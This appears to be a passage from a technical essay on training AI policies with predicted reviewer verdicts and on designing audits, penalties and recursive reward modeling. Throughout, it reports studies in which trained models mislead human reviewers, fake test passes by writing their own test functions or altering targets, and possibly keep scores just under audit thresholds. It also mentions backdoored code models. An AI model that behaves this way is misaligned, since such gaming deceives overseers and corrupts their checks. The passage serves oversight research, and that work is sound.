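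The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* collects proposals from a contest on the problem. One proposal is to favour reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, since a human simulator's answers should depend little on that state. This fails because a reporter can use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, and then describe that one. Its answers vary as required but are no more truthful than a human simulator's.

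Training on predicted verdicts makes the difficulty worse because the predictor is meant to be a human simulator, a model of what reviewers would conclude. Engineers fit it to the reviewers' verdict, *v*, so when reviewers make a systematic mistake, the predictor has a lower error if it repeats the mistake than if it reports the truth. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model that only predicts observations can still be very useful, as long as nobody uses it directly to plan. Using the predictor's output as a policy's reward is close to planning with it, since training searches for answers that will look good to the reviewers.

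Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training a model affects real reviewers' judgments in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long texts and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. Reviewers had three minutes to judge each argument or ten to judge each program. In all three experiments, training made reviewers approve more answers, but the answers were hardly more correct. The table shows how often reviewers accepted wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

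| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

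The reviewers stayed careful. They used the full three minutes on arguments both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540). The wrong arguments had become more consistent and seemed better supported. In a comparison where the researchers rewarded true correctness, the trained model improved at the task and misled reviewers far less often when it was wrong.

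A later critique in ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, questions how much these figures reveal about ordinary training. The critics found that the code had cut the texts so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model received none of the text. The policy could therefore still earn some reward by sounding right, but had almost no way to earn it with correct answers.

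The critics re-ran the experiment that used general chatbot preferences. They gave both models the full text, switched to a newer base model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, along with the reward. In another run, they kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the texts short again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text was not the only cause of the original result. The critics did not repeat the study with human reviewers or re-run the other two experiments. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

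Their correction matters for verdict prediction because it shows when the risk of gaming is greatest. If the policy can solve the problem and the predictor has access to the relevant facts, honest work may be the easiest way to score well. But a predictor that scores an argument about a database usually can't inspect the database, much like the reward model that was never given the text. And the policy may not be able to find correct answers to the hardest questions, which are the reason for using slow reviews.

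*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, tested something very close to a reward for predicted belief. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion on a political issue. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the program sent the one with the highest prediction. Among the open models that the researchers had prepared themselves, this selection increased the shift in participants' opinions by 2.32 percentage points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

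The researchers estimate that the number of checkable claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions they tested. When they told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. They conclude that the loss of accuracy may be a by-product of making more claims. If so, a policy can become less accurate even when the false claims are not what earns the reward. However, the participants were giving opinions and were not asked to check the facts, so the study is weak evidence about what a two-day reviewer would accept.

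The remedies for the predictor's errors do not help when the reviewers are fooled. A larger predictor predicts the reviewers' mistakes more accurately. Several predictors trained on the same verdicts will all learn those mistakes, so their agreement does not show that a verdict is correct. Hiding the predicted verdict from reviewers does not improve their judgment of the argument.

Wrong answers are also hard to detect from the model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that uses this activity to predict whether an answer is wrong. The probe separated good programs from bad ones almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when it saw a certain trigger, scoring 99.3% where chance is 50%. It did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own trained model. A detector that finds planted flaws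 may therefore miss flaws that emerge during training without being planted.

The remaining option is to improve the review, for instance by having reviewers run their own tests of the database under heavy load. Developers could also slip arguments with a known answer into the reviewers' work and track how many wrong ones pass. If that number rises during training, the policy is learning to convince the reviewers. For a fair test, the wrong arguments should come from the current policy and be ones that later events showed to be wrong, because planted flaws differ from discovered ones.

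### When the audit is not independent

In the arguments above, the reviewers reached their own conclusions, even if those were wrong. An audit can also fail because something it should be checking has influenced it. The simplest way this can happen is for reviewers to see the predicted verdict.

Suppose blind reviewers would pass 60% of a group of arguments that the predictor scores at 0.9. Reviewers who see the score move two-thirds of the way from their own pass rate towards it, so they pass 80%. Engineers see an error of 0.10 when the real error is 0.30. They recalibrate the predictor to 0.80 and show reviewers the new score, which again raises the pass rate and hides part of the error.

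| Audit round | Score shown | Reviewers pass | Error the audit shows | Real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 73% | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 69% | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 66% | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Each audit reveals only a third of the real error. The predictor eventually becomes accurate, but by the fourth round it is still less accurate than one blind audit round would have made it, and the policy has been training on inflated scores throughout. If reviewers deferred completely to the predictor's score, the audits would reveal no error and the score would stay at 0.9.

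The two-thirds figure is invented, but the effect is real. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate. They focused on 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about. The fact-checker was right on only 60.5% of these, and people without help did better. Different groups of raters then saw different parts of the fact-checker's work.

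Raters who saw the fact-checker's verdict with its reasoning, or with its confidence as a percentage, did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences it got wrong, even though the researchers had warned them that the rating might be incorrect. When the fact-checker was right, the verdict and reasoning raised accuracy from 71% to as much as 86%, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Raters who saw only the verdict also did worse on the fact-checker's mistakes, but the difference could have been chance. A verdict with a percentage is very similar to a displayed *f*.

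Raters avoided this problem when they saw only the search results and quotations that the fact-checker had collected. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker was right, and did not fall where it was wrong. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, this evidence no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the fact-checker's full output, with verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate than unaided raters. The raters were judging single sentences and spent about four minutes on each. A reviewer with two days has more time to form an independent opinion, but also more time to look for reasons to agree with the score.

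People may find it especially hard to ignore a predictor that is usually right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI advisers with a helpful record were significantly more persuasive than those with an unhelpful one. Advisers assigned to argue for a false answer succeeded 82% of the time, after conversations averaging little more than a minute. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind warn that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

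The remedy is a blind audit, which uses Dai's independent labelling and also hides which version of the policy wrote each answer. Reviewers can use an AI assistant to collect evidence, but it should give no overall verdict until they have recorded their own. Engineers can check whether blinding is worthwhile by giving the same answers to two groups of reviewers and showing the predictor's score to only one. The difference in pass rates measures the score's influence.

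Blinding cannot remove the policy's influence, because the policy controls which facts are mentioned, how much there is to check and how easy the answer is to follow. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the trained model's wrong programs were more tangled and had fewer separately named parts. Reviewers who could not follow the code had to rely on their own small tests. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of these tests, while the untrained model's typically failed the first one. In the persuasion study, conversations in the most persuasive conditions contained about 22 checkable claims on average, compared with fewer than 6 overall. When there are more claims, a reviewer with a fixed amount of time can check each one less thoroughly.

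The influence can be more direct if the policy uses tools. A policy that writes an argument and also runs the tests supporting it controls part of the evidence. If that evidence is misleading, the pass would still look well supported in an audit, and a longer review of the same test results would have the same result. Only evidence from a separate source would expose the problem.

A developer can reduce the policy's influence on reviewers by having them examine the question and the database, and write down what a good argument has to establish, before they read the policy's answer. Reviewers could also run their own tests on a copy of the database that the policy has never been able to change. The developer could limit the length of answers or have reviewers fail any argument they cannot follow. Failing those arguments gives the policy a reason to write clearly, but some correct arguments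 about difficult subjects will also fail.

The choice of which answers to audit can reveal the predictor's scores even if engineers hide them from reviewers. Reviewers who receive only answers with high predicted verdicts will soon realise that every answer scored high. Including answers with low and middling scores makes each answer's score harder to infer, but it uses up some of the developer's few reviews.

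## Choosing audits and using their results

Even a blind and careful audit covers only one answer. How much it improves training depends on how engineers chose that answer and what they do with the verdict.

Suppose the predictor gives a flawed database argument a score of 0.9, reviewers audit 5% of answers, and their verdict on this argument is 0. Engineers can use the verdict in three ways. They can add it to the predictor's training data and leave the policy's reward alone. They can replace the reward on the audited answer with the verdict. Or they can apply a statistical correction that enlarges the reward change on audited answers to make up for the unaudited ones. The table shows the reward the argument would get in each case.

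| Use of the verdict | Reward if nobody audits | Reward if reviewers audit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the predictor only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Replace the reward | 0.9 | 0 | 0.855 |
| Correct the reward statistically | 0.9 | −17.1 | 0 |

A scheme that audits only for calibration uses the first row. Its main advantage is that verdicts can arrive late, because they change only the scores of later answers. Training doesn't have to wait for a review or go back and update on outdated answers.

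But this use gives up any guarantee about the rewards, which are only as good as the predictor. If the predictor doesn't learn to correct an error from its audits, that error stays in the rewards for the rest of training. This use also gives up deterrence, because the flawed argument keeps its reward of 0.9.

When 5% of cases are audited, replacing the reward moves the average reward only 5% of the way from *f* to *v*, so developers who rely on replacement usually add a penalty.

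### An unbiased reward and its noise

The statistical correction is

r = f + (A/p)(v − f)

where *A* is 1 if reviewers audit the answer and 0 if they don't. With *f* = 0.9, *v* = 0 and *p* = 0.05, an unaudited argument gets 0.9. An audited one gets 0.9 + 20 × (0 − 0.9) = −17.1. The average is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × (−17.1) = 0, which is the verdict.

The average equals *v* whatever the predictor outputs. Statisticians call estimators of this type doubly robust. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) uses one to train language models on readers' ratings. Its estimate adds a model's predicted ratings to a weighted sum of the model's errors on texts that people rated. The estimate is unbiased if either the predictions or the sampling probabilities are right. When a developer assigns texts or audits at random with known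 probabilities, those probabilities are right by construction, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is wrong.

The proof assumes that the predictor was trained on a separate sample, so in the training loop *f* must be the predictor's score from before the audit. If engineers train the predictor on the failed argument before calculating *v* − *f*, the predictor may have memorised the verdict, and the error will look smaller than it was.

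The price is noise. For a single answer, the variance of the corrected reward is

(v − f)² × (1 − p)/p

For the flawed argument, the variance is 0.81 × 19 = 15.4, so the standard deviation is 3.9 on a reward that is supposed to lie between 0 and 1. If the predictor had given the argument 0.1, the audited reward would have been −1.9, the variance 0.19 and the standard deviation 0.44. The average reward would still be 0.

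Over many answers, the added variance is the predictor's average squared error times (1 − p)/p. The next table uses the 100 answers from the calibration discussion, 60 of which pass.

| Predictor | Average squared error | Added variance at p = 1% | At p = 5% | At p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (f is always 0) | 0.60 | 59.4 | 11.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 for every answer | 0.28 | 27.7 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0.24 | 23.8 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
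| 0.9 for half, 0.3 for the other half | 0.15 | 14.9 | 2.9 | 0.6 |

The best predictor in the table cuts the noise by a factor of 4, but auditing 20% of answers instead of 1% cuts it by a factor of about 25. When only 1% are audited, even the best predictor leaves a standard deviation of nearly 4. Lin and colleagues' analysis also finds that a predictor helps only if it predicts better than a constant guess and scores many more texts than people do.

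The formula is much more useful for measuring the average verdict than for single rewards, because the noise averages out over many answers. With 100,000 answers, 1% of them audited, and a squared error of 0.24, the corrected average verdict has a standard error of about 0.015. An engineer could then tell a policy with a 55% pass rate from one with an 80% pass rate, which is impossible from the reward alone.

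### What random audits can catch

With random audits of 1% of outputs, a fault that appears in 1,000 outputs should turn up in about 10 audits. A fault that appears in 10 outputs has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of turning up in any audit.

| Outputs with the fault | Expected number audited | Chance that at least one is audited |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 300 | 3 | 95% |
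| 1,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

Random audits work better for training than for preventing accidents. An error that training reinforces becomes common, so the audits will eventually find it. An error that appears in only ten outputs may be missed, and it barely affects the policy's training, but one of those outputs could still persuade the company to adopt a method that loses records.

The odds also assume that the review finds the fault in every faulty answer it reads. In the earlier example of arguments that had become more convincing, reviewers passed 36 of 48 wrong ones. If the review missed faults at that rate, the 1,000 faulty outputs would produce 2.5 failed verdicts on average instead of 10, and there would be an 8% chance of none.

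### Frequent small fines and rare large ones

Random audits take a lot of resources, and the economic theory of deterrence offers some support for carrying out very few and punishing heavily. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker, who modelled offenders as weighing the gain from a crime against the probability of detection and the severity of punishment. If only the product of probability and severity matters, a 2% chance of a fine of 50 should deter as well as a 20% chance of a fine of 5, with a tenth of the audits.

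Wang and colleagues tested this on their small Qwen policy and Qwen reward model. Their program audited each answer with probability *p* and gave the audited answers

gold reward − F × max(0, unbacked reward − tolerance)

where *F* sets the size of the fine. The tolerance was the 90th percentile of unbacked reward before reinforcement learning, so ordinary errors in the reward model cost the policy nothing. The researchers kept *p* × *F* at 1. An answer whose unbacked reward was 0.5 above the tolerance therefore paid 25 with a 2% chance or 2.5 with a 20% chance, for the same expected fine of 0.5. Short pilot runs had shown that smaller expected fines did little.

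The audits feed the gold reward into training, so the gold reward is no longer a neutral measure of the result. The researchers used the Gemma judges' preferences instead.

| Audits | Share of answers audited | Size of fine, *F* | Judges preferred the trained policy | Unbacked share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Random, replacement without a fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 0.37 |
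| Random | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| Random | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Random | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Targeted | about 8% | 20 | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| Gold reward for every answer | 100% | – | 75.7% | −0.26 |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. The judges' preference rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate *p* (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Audits at a 2% rate were barely better than none, but they halved the unbacked share, so a developer who looked only at that share would have thought they worked well. At 5%, replacement alone added 1.4 points, while replacement with a fine added 4.3.

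Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise in training. With 2% audits, the lowest advantage for any answer was −28.7, compared with −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits, so a few fined answers dominated each update. A policy also differs from Becker's offender, who can be deterred by a fine that nobody has paid yet. Training changes a policy only through the rewards its answers receive, and a 2% audit rate covers about ten answers in a batch of 512.

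Each condition had only two or three training runs. The penalties also depend on a gold reward that is available immediately, so the result applies to human reviews only if the developer pauses training to wait for the verdicts.

### Audits that look for trouble

In the targeted condition, the program chose answers to audit by score instead of at random. It audited an answer whenever the Qwen reward model's score exceeded a Llama reward model's by more than a fixed threshold, on the theory that a large disagreement signals an overrated answer. The researchers set the threshold so that it would select 5% of answers before training.

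As the policy changed, the two reward models disagreed more, and the share of answers audited rose to about 8%. Targeted audits got the best result of any partial scheme, but they also used more audits than the 5% random condition. The gain in the judges' preference per thousand audits was practically the same, at 0.28 points for random selection and 0.26 for targeting. Targeting's 2-point lead over 5% random audits was within the range of chance.

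A policy can also avoid audits by keeping its disagreement scores just below a fixed threshold. Economists look for similar behavior in tax data, where an unusual number of taxpayers reporting incomes just under a threshold suggests that people are adjusting their behavior to avoid it. Wang and colleagues applied the same test to the disagreement scores. Under targeted audits, there were 3.7% more answers just below the threshold than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The 95% interval for the difference, −0.2 to 7.6 points, includes zero. The audit rate also rose, so the policy was not avoiding audits on most answers. This is weak evidence of avoidance, but it is in the direction that theory predicts, and the effect could be stronger with a longer run or a more capable policy.

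*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger advantage for targeting. Its policies earned reward by passing a quick automatic check, and the audit was a stricter check that separated correct answers from false passes. In one task, a 4-billion-parameter model solved LeetCode programming problems and could cheat by writing its own test function, which the grader then ran. In the other, Countdown-Code, a 3-billion-parameter model had to write an arithmetic expression that reached a target number, and could cheat by changing the target in its own file. The researchers first trained each model until about a quarter of its answers were false passes, then trained it for 40 more steps with different audits.

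The right penalty for a false pass caught by an audit depends on how training compares each answer's reward with its group's average. In the LeetCode task, a pass earned 3.5 and a well-formed failure 0.5. Suppose a group of 16 answers contains four false passes and 12 failures. The average is 1.25, so each false pass is 2.25 above it and each failure 0.75 below. If an audit catches all four false passes and lowers their rewards to 0.5, all 16 answers have the same reward and the group has no effect on training. If it lowers them to −2.5, the average becomes −0.25, with each false pass 2.25 below it and each failure 0.75 above, which exactly reverses the original push. In general, this reversal requires giving each caught false pass a reward of 2b − a, where *a* is the reward for a pass and *b* the reward for a failure.

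The best groups to audit are those with few passes, because a false pass there has a larger advantage after division by the standard deviation. That advantage is 3.75 when the false pass is the only pass among 16 answers, but 0.56 when 12 of the 16 pass. Li and colleagues' program therefore audited whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest passes, until it had checked 33% of the passes in the LeetCode batch or 28% in Countdown-Code.

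| LeetCode audits, with a reward of −2.5 for false passes | False passes in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single passes chosen at random | 46% to 56% |
| Whole groups in random order | 36% to 52% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | near 0% |

The ranges cover three runs each. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first also used about half as many audits as the random designs, because the budget was a share of the passes and there were soon fewer false passes to check. The size of the penalty mattered as much as the choice of groups. When the researchers audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step but gave false passes only the failure reward of 0.5, 46% of late answers were still false passes, compared with 42% when they chose eight groups at random.

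A harsher penalty did not make up for a smaller audit budget. The method failed in both runs with 10% of passes audited and succeeded in both with 20%. When the researchers kept the 10% budget and lowered the reward for a false pass from −2.5 to −11.5, false passes fell to 2%, then climbed to 45% with continued training. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that harsher penalties are a poor substitute for more frequent audits.

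### What the noise does to a policy

Li and colleagues also tested the statistical correction on Countdown-Code, where a pass earned 1.2. They wanted each false pass to earn −0.8 on average, so with a 28% audit probability, a caught false pass received 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28 = −5.94.

The correction brought false passes below 1% in all three runs, but the resulting policies solved 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points fewer new problems than policies trained with the fewest-passes design on the same budget. A second unbiased method, which corrected the advantages of whole groups instead of single rewards, did 8.0 to 11.5 points worse than the fewest-passes design. Auditing every pass stayed within about two points of that design, which used only 28% as many audits. Both methods match the result of auditing every pass on average, so their losses came from noise around that average and from how they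 spread their audits. In a single run, giving low-pass groups a higher audit probability recovered most of the second method's loss.

The correction failed when the training program also divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, as in the DeepSeek-AI recipe. Suppose a group of eight answers has four false passes and four failures, and the audit catches one false pass and gives it −5.94. That answer's advantage is about −2.4. The penalty lowers the group's average so much that every other answer gets a positive advantage, about +0.6 for each uncaught false pass and less for each failure. Averaged over all possible audits, training would make false passes slightly more likely. In the one run that combined the correction with this division, 19% of late answers were false passes.

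For slow reviews, these results are useful mainly as warnings, because the stricter check was immediate and reliable and took little work. One Countdown-Code run used about 1,500 checks for 40 training steps, which would take about 7,500 hours if each check were a five-hour review. Li and colleagues didn't test a stricter check that takes a lot of work or makes mistakes.

Their theory may still help a developer decide in advance whether a budget is large enough. Before training, the researchers used about 1,000 prompts to calculate the average advantage that false passes would receive under each audit design. The sign of this average correctly predicted whether false passes would disappear or persist in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded predictions beforehand. Its size was less informative, since a rule that improved the average further did worse in training.

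### Correcting the update instead of the reward

Moya and colleagues, who showed that a checker's errors cannot be found from a training log, use audits to change the direction of the update. Their program collects the accepted answers that audits found to be wrong and calculates which change to the policy would make those answers less likely. It then removes any part of that change that would speed up or slow down the growth in accepted answers, and applies the rest alongside ordinary training.

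The removal matters because making wrong answers less likely can also make similar correct ones less likely. Suppose a checker accepts 80% of the policy's answers, with 36% of all answers accepted but wrong and 44% accepted and correct. If the correction cuts the accepted but wrong share to 20% and the checker still accepts 80%, the accepted and correct share has to rise to 60%.

The researchers tried this on a half-billion-parameter model that had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and every prompt included a hint that got those two right and the earlier ones wrong. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers on new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the program audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when it audited a random quarter of them.

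One verdict in four was enough here because nearly all the wrong answers could be reached by copying the same kind of hint, so suppressing the audited ones suppressed the rest. Arguments about a database can be wrong in many ways, so the same fraction may not be enough for them. The guarantee also assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer, but a verdict predictor will often mark down correct answers. The share of correct answers can then fall even while accepted errors become rarer.

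### When auditors respond to incentives

In the experiments above, the researchers fixed the audit rate and a program carried out the audits. Agarwal and colleagues study what happens when the auditor is also a model in training and needs an incentive to audit. Suppose a model gains 0.5 by giving a persuasive wrong answer and loses 5 if an audit catches it. On average, it benefits from giving such answers only if the audit probability is below 0.5/5, or 10%. The auditor gains 1 for each wrong answer it catches and loses 0.1 for each audit, so it benefits from auditing only while more than 10% of answers are wrong.

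These two conditions produce an equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its behavior alone. The auditor checks 10% of answers, and 10% of answers are wrong. If the designer doubles the penalty to 10, a 5% risk of an audit is enough to deter the model, so the auditor checks only 5% of answers, but 10% of answers are still wrong. The heavier penalty reduces audits without reducing errors, because the auditor's own rewards determine how many errors make auditing worthwhile. Agarwal and colleagues add that learning agents may never settle at this equilibrium, and they propose changing the rewards as the two models adapt. In their programming experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut invented or mistaken code by up to 52% relative to their best alternatives.

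Human review can drift in the same way. If the last fifty database arguments all passed, a manager may cut the review hours, and a tired reviewer may stop running test programs. Choosing audits at random, at a rate fixed in advance, protects against the first problem but not the second.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, examine an auditor who commits to a policy beforehand. Their model concerns people who apply for benefits or credit and may misreport their circumstances. The expected payoff of a false claim is the payment minus the audit probability times the penalty. To hold that payoff at the same level *u* for every type of claim, the auditor sets

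audit probability = (payment − u) / penalty

With a penalty of 3 and *u* = 0.1, claims rewarded at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 need audit probabilities of about 7%, 17% and 27% to deter false claims. If an auditor checked only the claims rewarded at 0.9, false claimants would switch to those rewarded at 0.6.

In this model, larger penalties and cheaper audits never hurt the auditor. A larger penalty also makes false claims less attractive at a fixed audit rate. In Agarwal and colleagues' equilibrium, by contrast, a larger penalty only leads the auditor to check less often, and the share of wrong answers stays the same. The results differ because an auditor who has committed to a rate doesn't lower it when people make fewer false claims. Das and colleagues also find that, under certain assumptions, an auditor gains nothing by adjusting the audit probabilities after seeing the claims.

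This suggests that in training, the probability of an audit should rise gradually with the predicted verdict, so that there is no threshold for answers to cluster below. The analogy is limited, though, because benefit claimants know the rules and reason about them, while training only shifts a policy towards what has earned reward.

### Why the experiments disagree about random audits

Three experiments seem to support different ways of choosing audits. Wang and colleagues found random audits about as efficient as targeted ones, Li and colleagues found that random audits failed, and in LM2LM, auditing the highest-rated proposals beat auditing random ones. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in how the experiments used the audit results.

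In LM2LM, the results went only to the predictor, so a few experiments on a harmful change could lower the score of every later proposal that included it. The most valuable audits were therefore on the proposals that training was about to reinforce, because an error there would have spread fastest. (The random version also suffered from one misleading result, so the size of the gap may be partly luck.)

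Wang and colleagues' audits changed only the reward of the audited answer, so one audit could not correct other similar answers. Their penalties also grew as audits became rarer, which kept the expected penalty constant. Li and colleagues' random audits failed when the penalty was fixed regardless of the audit probability. When they enlarged the penalty to match that probability, random audits suppressed false passes but reduced accuracy, as described above. The two results are compatible because random audits can deter if the penalty is large enough to offset the lower chance of an audit, but large penalties make training noisy.

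LM2LM is the closest match for a verdict predictor with slow human reviews, because late verdicts can do little except improve the predictor. This favours spending a good part of the review budget on high-scoring answers, but engineers also need to look for answers that the predictor wrongly marks down. *How to post-train on a surrogate* proposes sampling from the optimized policy but giving extra weight to outputs to which that policy now gives low probability, which covers both overrated and underrated answers.

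### Why some audits must stay random

Audits of only high-scoring answers find errors but cannot measure how common errors are among all answers. Suppose the predictor gives 0.9 to 1,000 of 10,000 answers and 0.5 to the rest, and half of the answers in each group would pass. The predictor is 0.40 too high on the first group and exactly right on the second, so its average error is 0.04. Engineers who audit only the first group will find an error of 0.40. If they lower every score by that amount, they will make 9,000 correct scores wrong.

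Engineers can correct for uneven selection by weighting each verdict by 1 divided by its audit probability. They can then choose audits unevenly to get a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that the estimate is most precise when audits are more frequent where the predictor's expected squared error is large. In the standard solution, the audit probability is proportional to the square root of that error.

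For example, suppose the predicted verdicts have an expected squared error of 0.01 on 900 easy answers and 0.25 on 100 hard ones, and the company can do 50 reviews. If it audits each answer with a 5% probability, the random choice of audits alone gives the estimated average verdict a standard error of about 0.025. Auditing the easy answers with a probability of 3.6% and the hard ones with 17.9% lowers that to about 0.019 with the same number of reviews.

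Weighting each verdict by the inverse of its audit probability works only if every answer has some chance of an audit and engineers record that chance. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) warns that small probabilities produce large weights and unstable estimates. At a probability of 0.1%, one verdict counts for 1,000 answers. If engineers never audit arguments with scores below 0.2, they cannot use weights to estimate how many good ones they are discouraging. The formula for assigning reviews also relies on expected errors, which are the predictor's own estimates or come from past audits. If a policy has found a new weakness, it will therefore produce overrated answers where the formula assigns few reviews.

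A separate stream of randomly chosen audits avoids these problems. Every answer has the same chance of being audited, so the plain average of *v* − *f* estimates the error term, and the policy can't drift toward answers that a selection rule would rarely pick. Engineers can add the random verdicts to the predictor's training data, but only after calculating the error using the scores that the policy received as rewards.

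### A worked audit budget

Suppose a company plans a training run with 100,000 scored answers about its database and can pay for 5,000 hours of reviewing, or 1,000 five-hour reviews. It trains in five rounds of 20,000 answers, pausing after each. The verdicts go only to the predictor, not directly into the reward.

| When | Which answers | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Random answers from the starting policy | 200 |
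| After each round | Random answers from that round | 60 × 5 = 300 |
| After each round | Answers with scores far above their group's average | 60 × 5 = 300 |
| After each round | Kinds of answer that the policy has almost stopped writing | 20 × 5 = 100 |
| After training | Random answers from the final policy | 100 |

This budget is too small for the statistical correction. The random stream covers only 0.3% of a round's answers, so even a predictor with a squared error of 0.16 would give the corrected rewards a variance of about 53.

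The 60 random reviews in a round have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that appears in 5% of answers, but only a 45% chance for a fault that appears in 1%. They also measure the predictor's average error to within about 0.10 either way. Suppose that after the second round, the sampled answers have an average predicted score of 0.78, but only 35 of the 60 (58%) pass review. The predictor is then about 0.20 too generous, probably between 0.10 and 0.30, so the policy has been exploiting it.

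The targeted reviews can show the engineers where the predictor is wrong. If 25 of the 60 high-scoring arguments fail, and 19 of the 25 skip simultaneous saves, the engineers know which scores to correct. They recalibrate the predictor, restore the policy they saved before the second round, and repeat the round with the new scores. The repeat needs its own audits, so the company should keep some reviews in reserve or accept fewer rounds.

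The 140 reviews after each round take 700 hours, or one working week for 20 reviewers, so five rounds add five weeks to the run. If each review also required a month-long test, five rounds would take at least five months, and the company might prefer to run only two rounds.

After training, 70 of the final 100 arguments pass, so the policy's true pass rate is probably between 61% and 79%. If the company had decided beforehand to use the policy only if its true pass rate was at least 75%, 100 reviews would be too few to tell whether it qualified. Narrowing the range to five points either way would take about 320 reviews, or 1,600 hours.

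## How this relates to recursive reward modeling and debate

The company in the worked budget could do only 1,000 reviews because each one took five hours. Predicted verdicts let it train its AI with that few reviews. Recursive reward modeling instead tries to shorten each review by giving reviewers AI assistants. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed this approach for work that people struggle to judge unaided because it is very technical or complex, or its effects appear late.

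The first level is ordinary reward modeling, in which people judge an AI system's work directly. At each later level, the system from the level below helps people judge a new system's work. One of the paper's examples is an AI that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every score would take too long, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel.

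### Two levels with the database argument

**Level 1** trains a test writer, which takes one step of an argument about the database and writes a small program that should fail if the step is false. An engineer can run the program and judge in ten minutes whether it really tests the step. Suppose engineers make 3,000 such judgments, which takes 500 hours. A reward model trained on these judgments provides the scores used to train the test writer.

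**Level 2** trains the argument writer. A reviewer gives each step of its argument to the test writer, reads the results and looks closely at any step whose test failed. For the fifth step, the test writer might produce the program the colleague wrote by hand, in which two saves start at the same time. Suppose the review now takes one hour instead of five. A second reward model learns to predict the reviewers' verdicts, and its predictions are used to train the argument writer.

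The scheme depends on judging work being easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues assume this holds for many tasks, but they note that checking a bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as working out the answer. Asking for an explanation usually makes checking easier than answering again.

The reviewer also has to divide the judging so that the parts cover everything. If the test writer checks only the steps that appear in the argument, nobody checks whether a step about power cuts is missing, and the argument writer isn't penalized for leaving it out. Leike and colleagues suggest that one AI could propose how to divide the evaluation while another looks for omissions.

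### Cheaper reviews and fewer reviews

Recursive reward modeling and training on predicted verdicts overlap because both reward the policy with a learned prediction of a judgment. At level 2, the argument writer's reward is a prediction of what a reviewer with a test writer would conclude, so people don't have to judge every answer. Recursive reward modeling also provides a way to produce the judgment, while training on predicted verdicts uses random audits and recalibration to manage with few judgments. The invented figures below are for 100,000 scored answers and include the 500 hours spent training the test writer.

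| Scheme | Reviews | Hours per review | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided review of every answer | 100,000 | 5 | 500,000 |
| Assisted review of every answer | 100,000 | 1 | 100,500 |
| Unaided review of 1% | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 |
| Assisted review of 1% | 1,000 | 1 | 1,500 |

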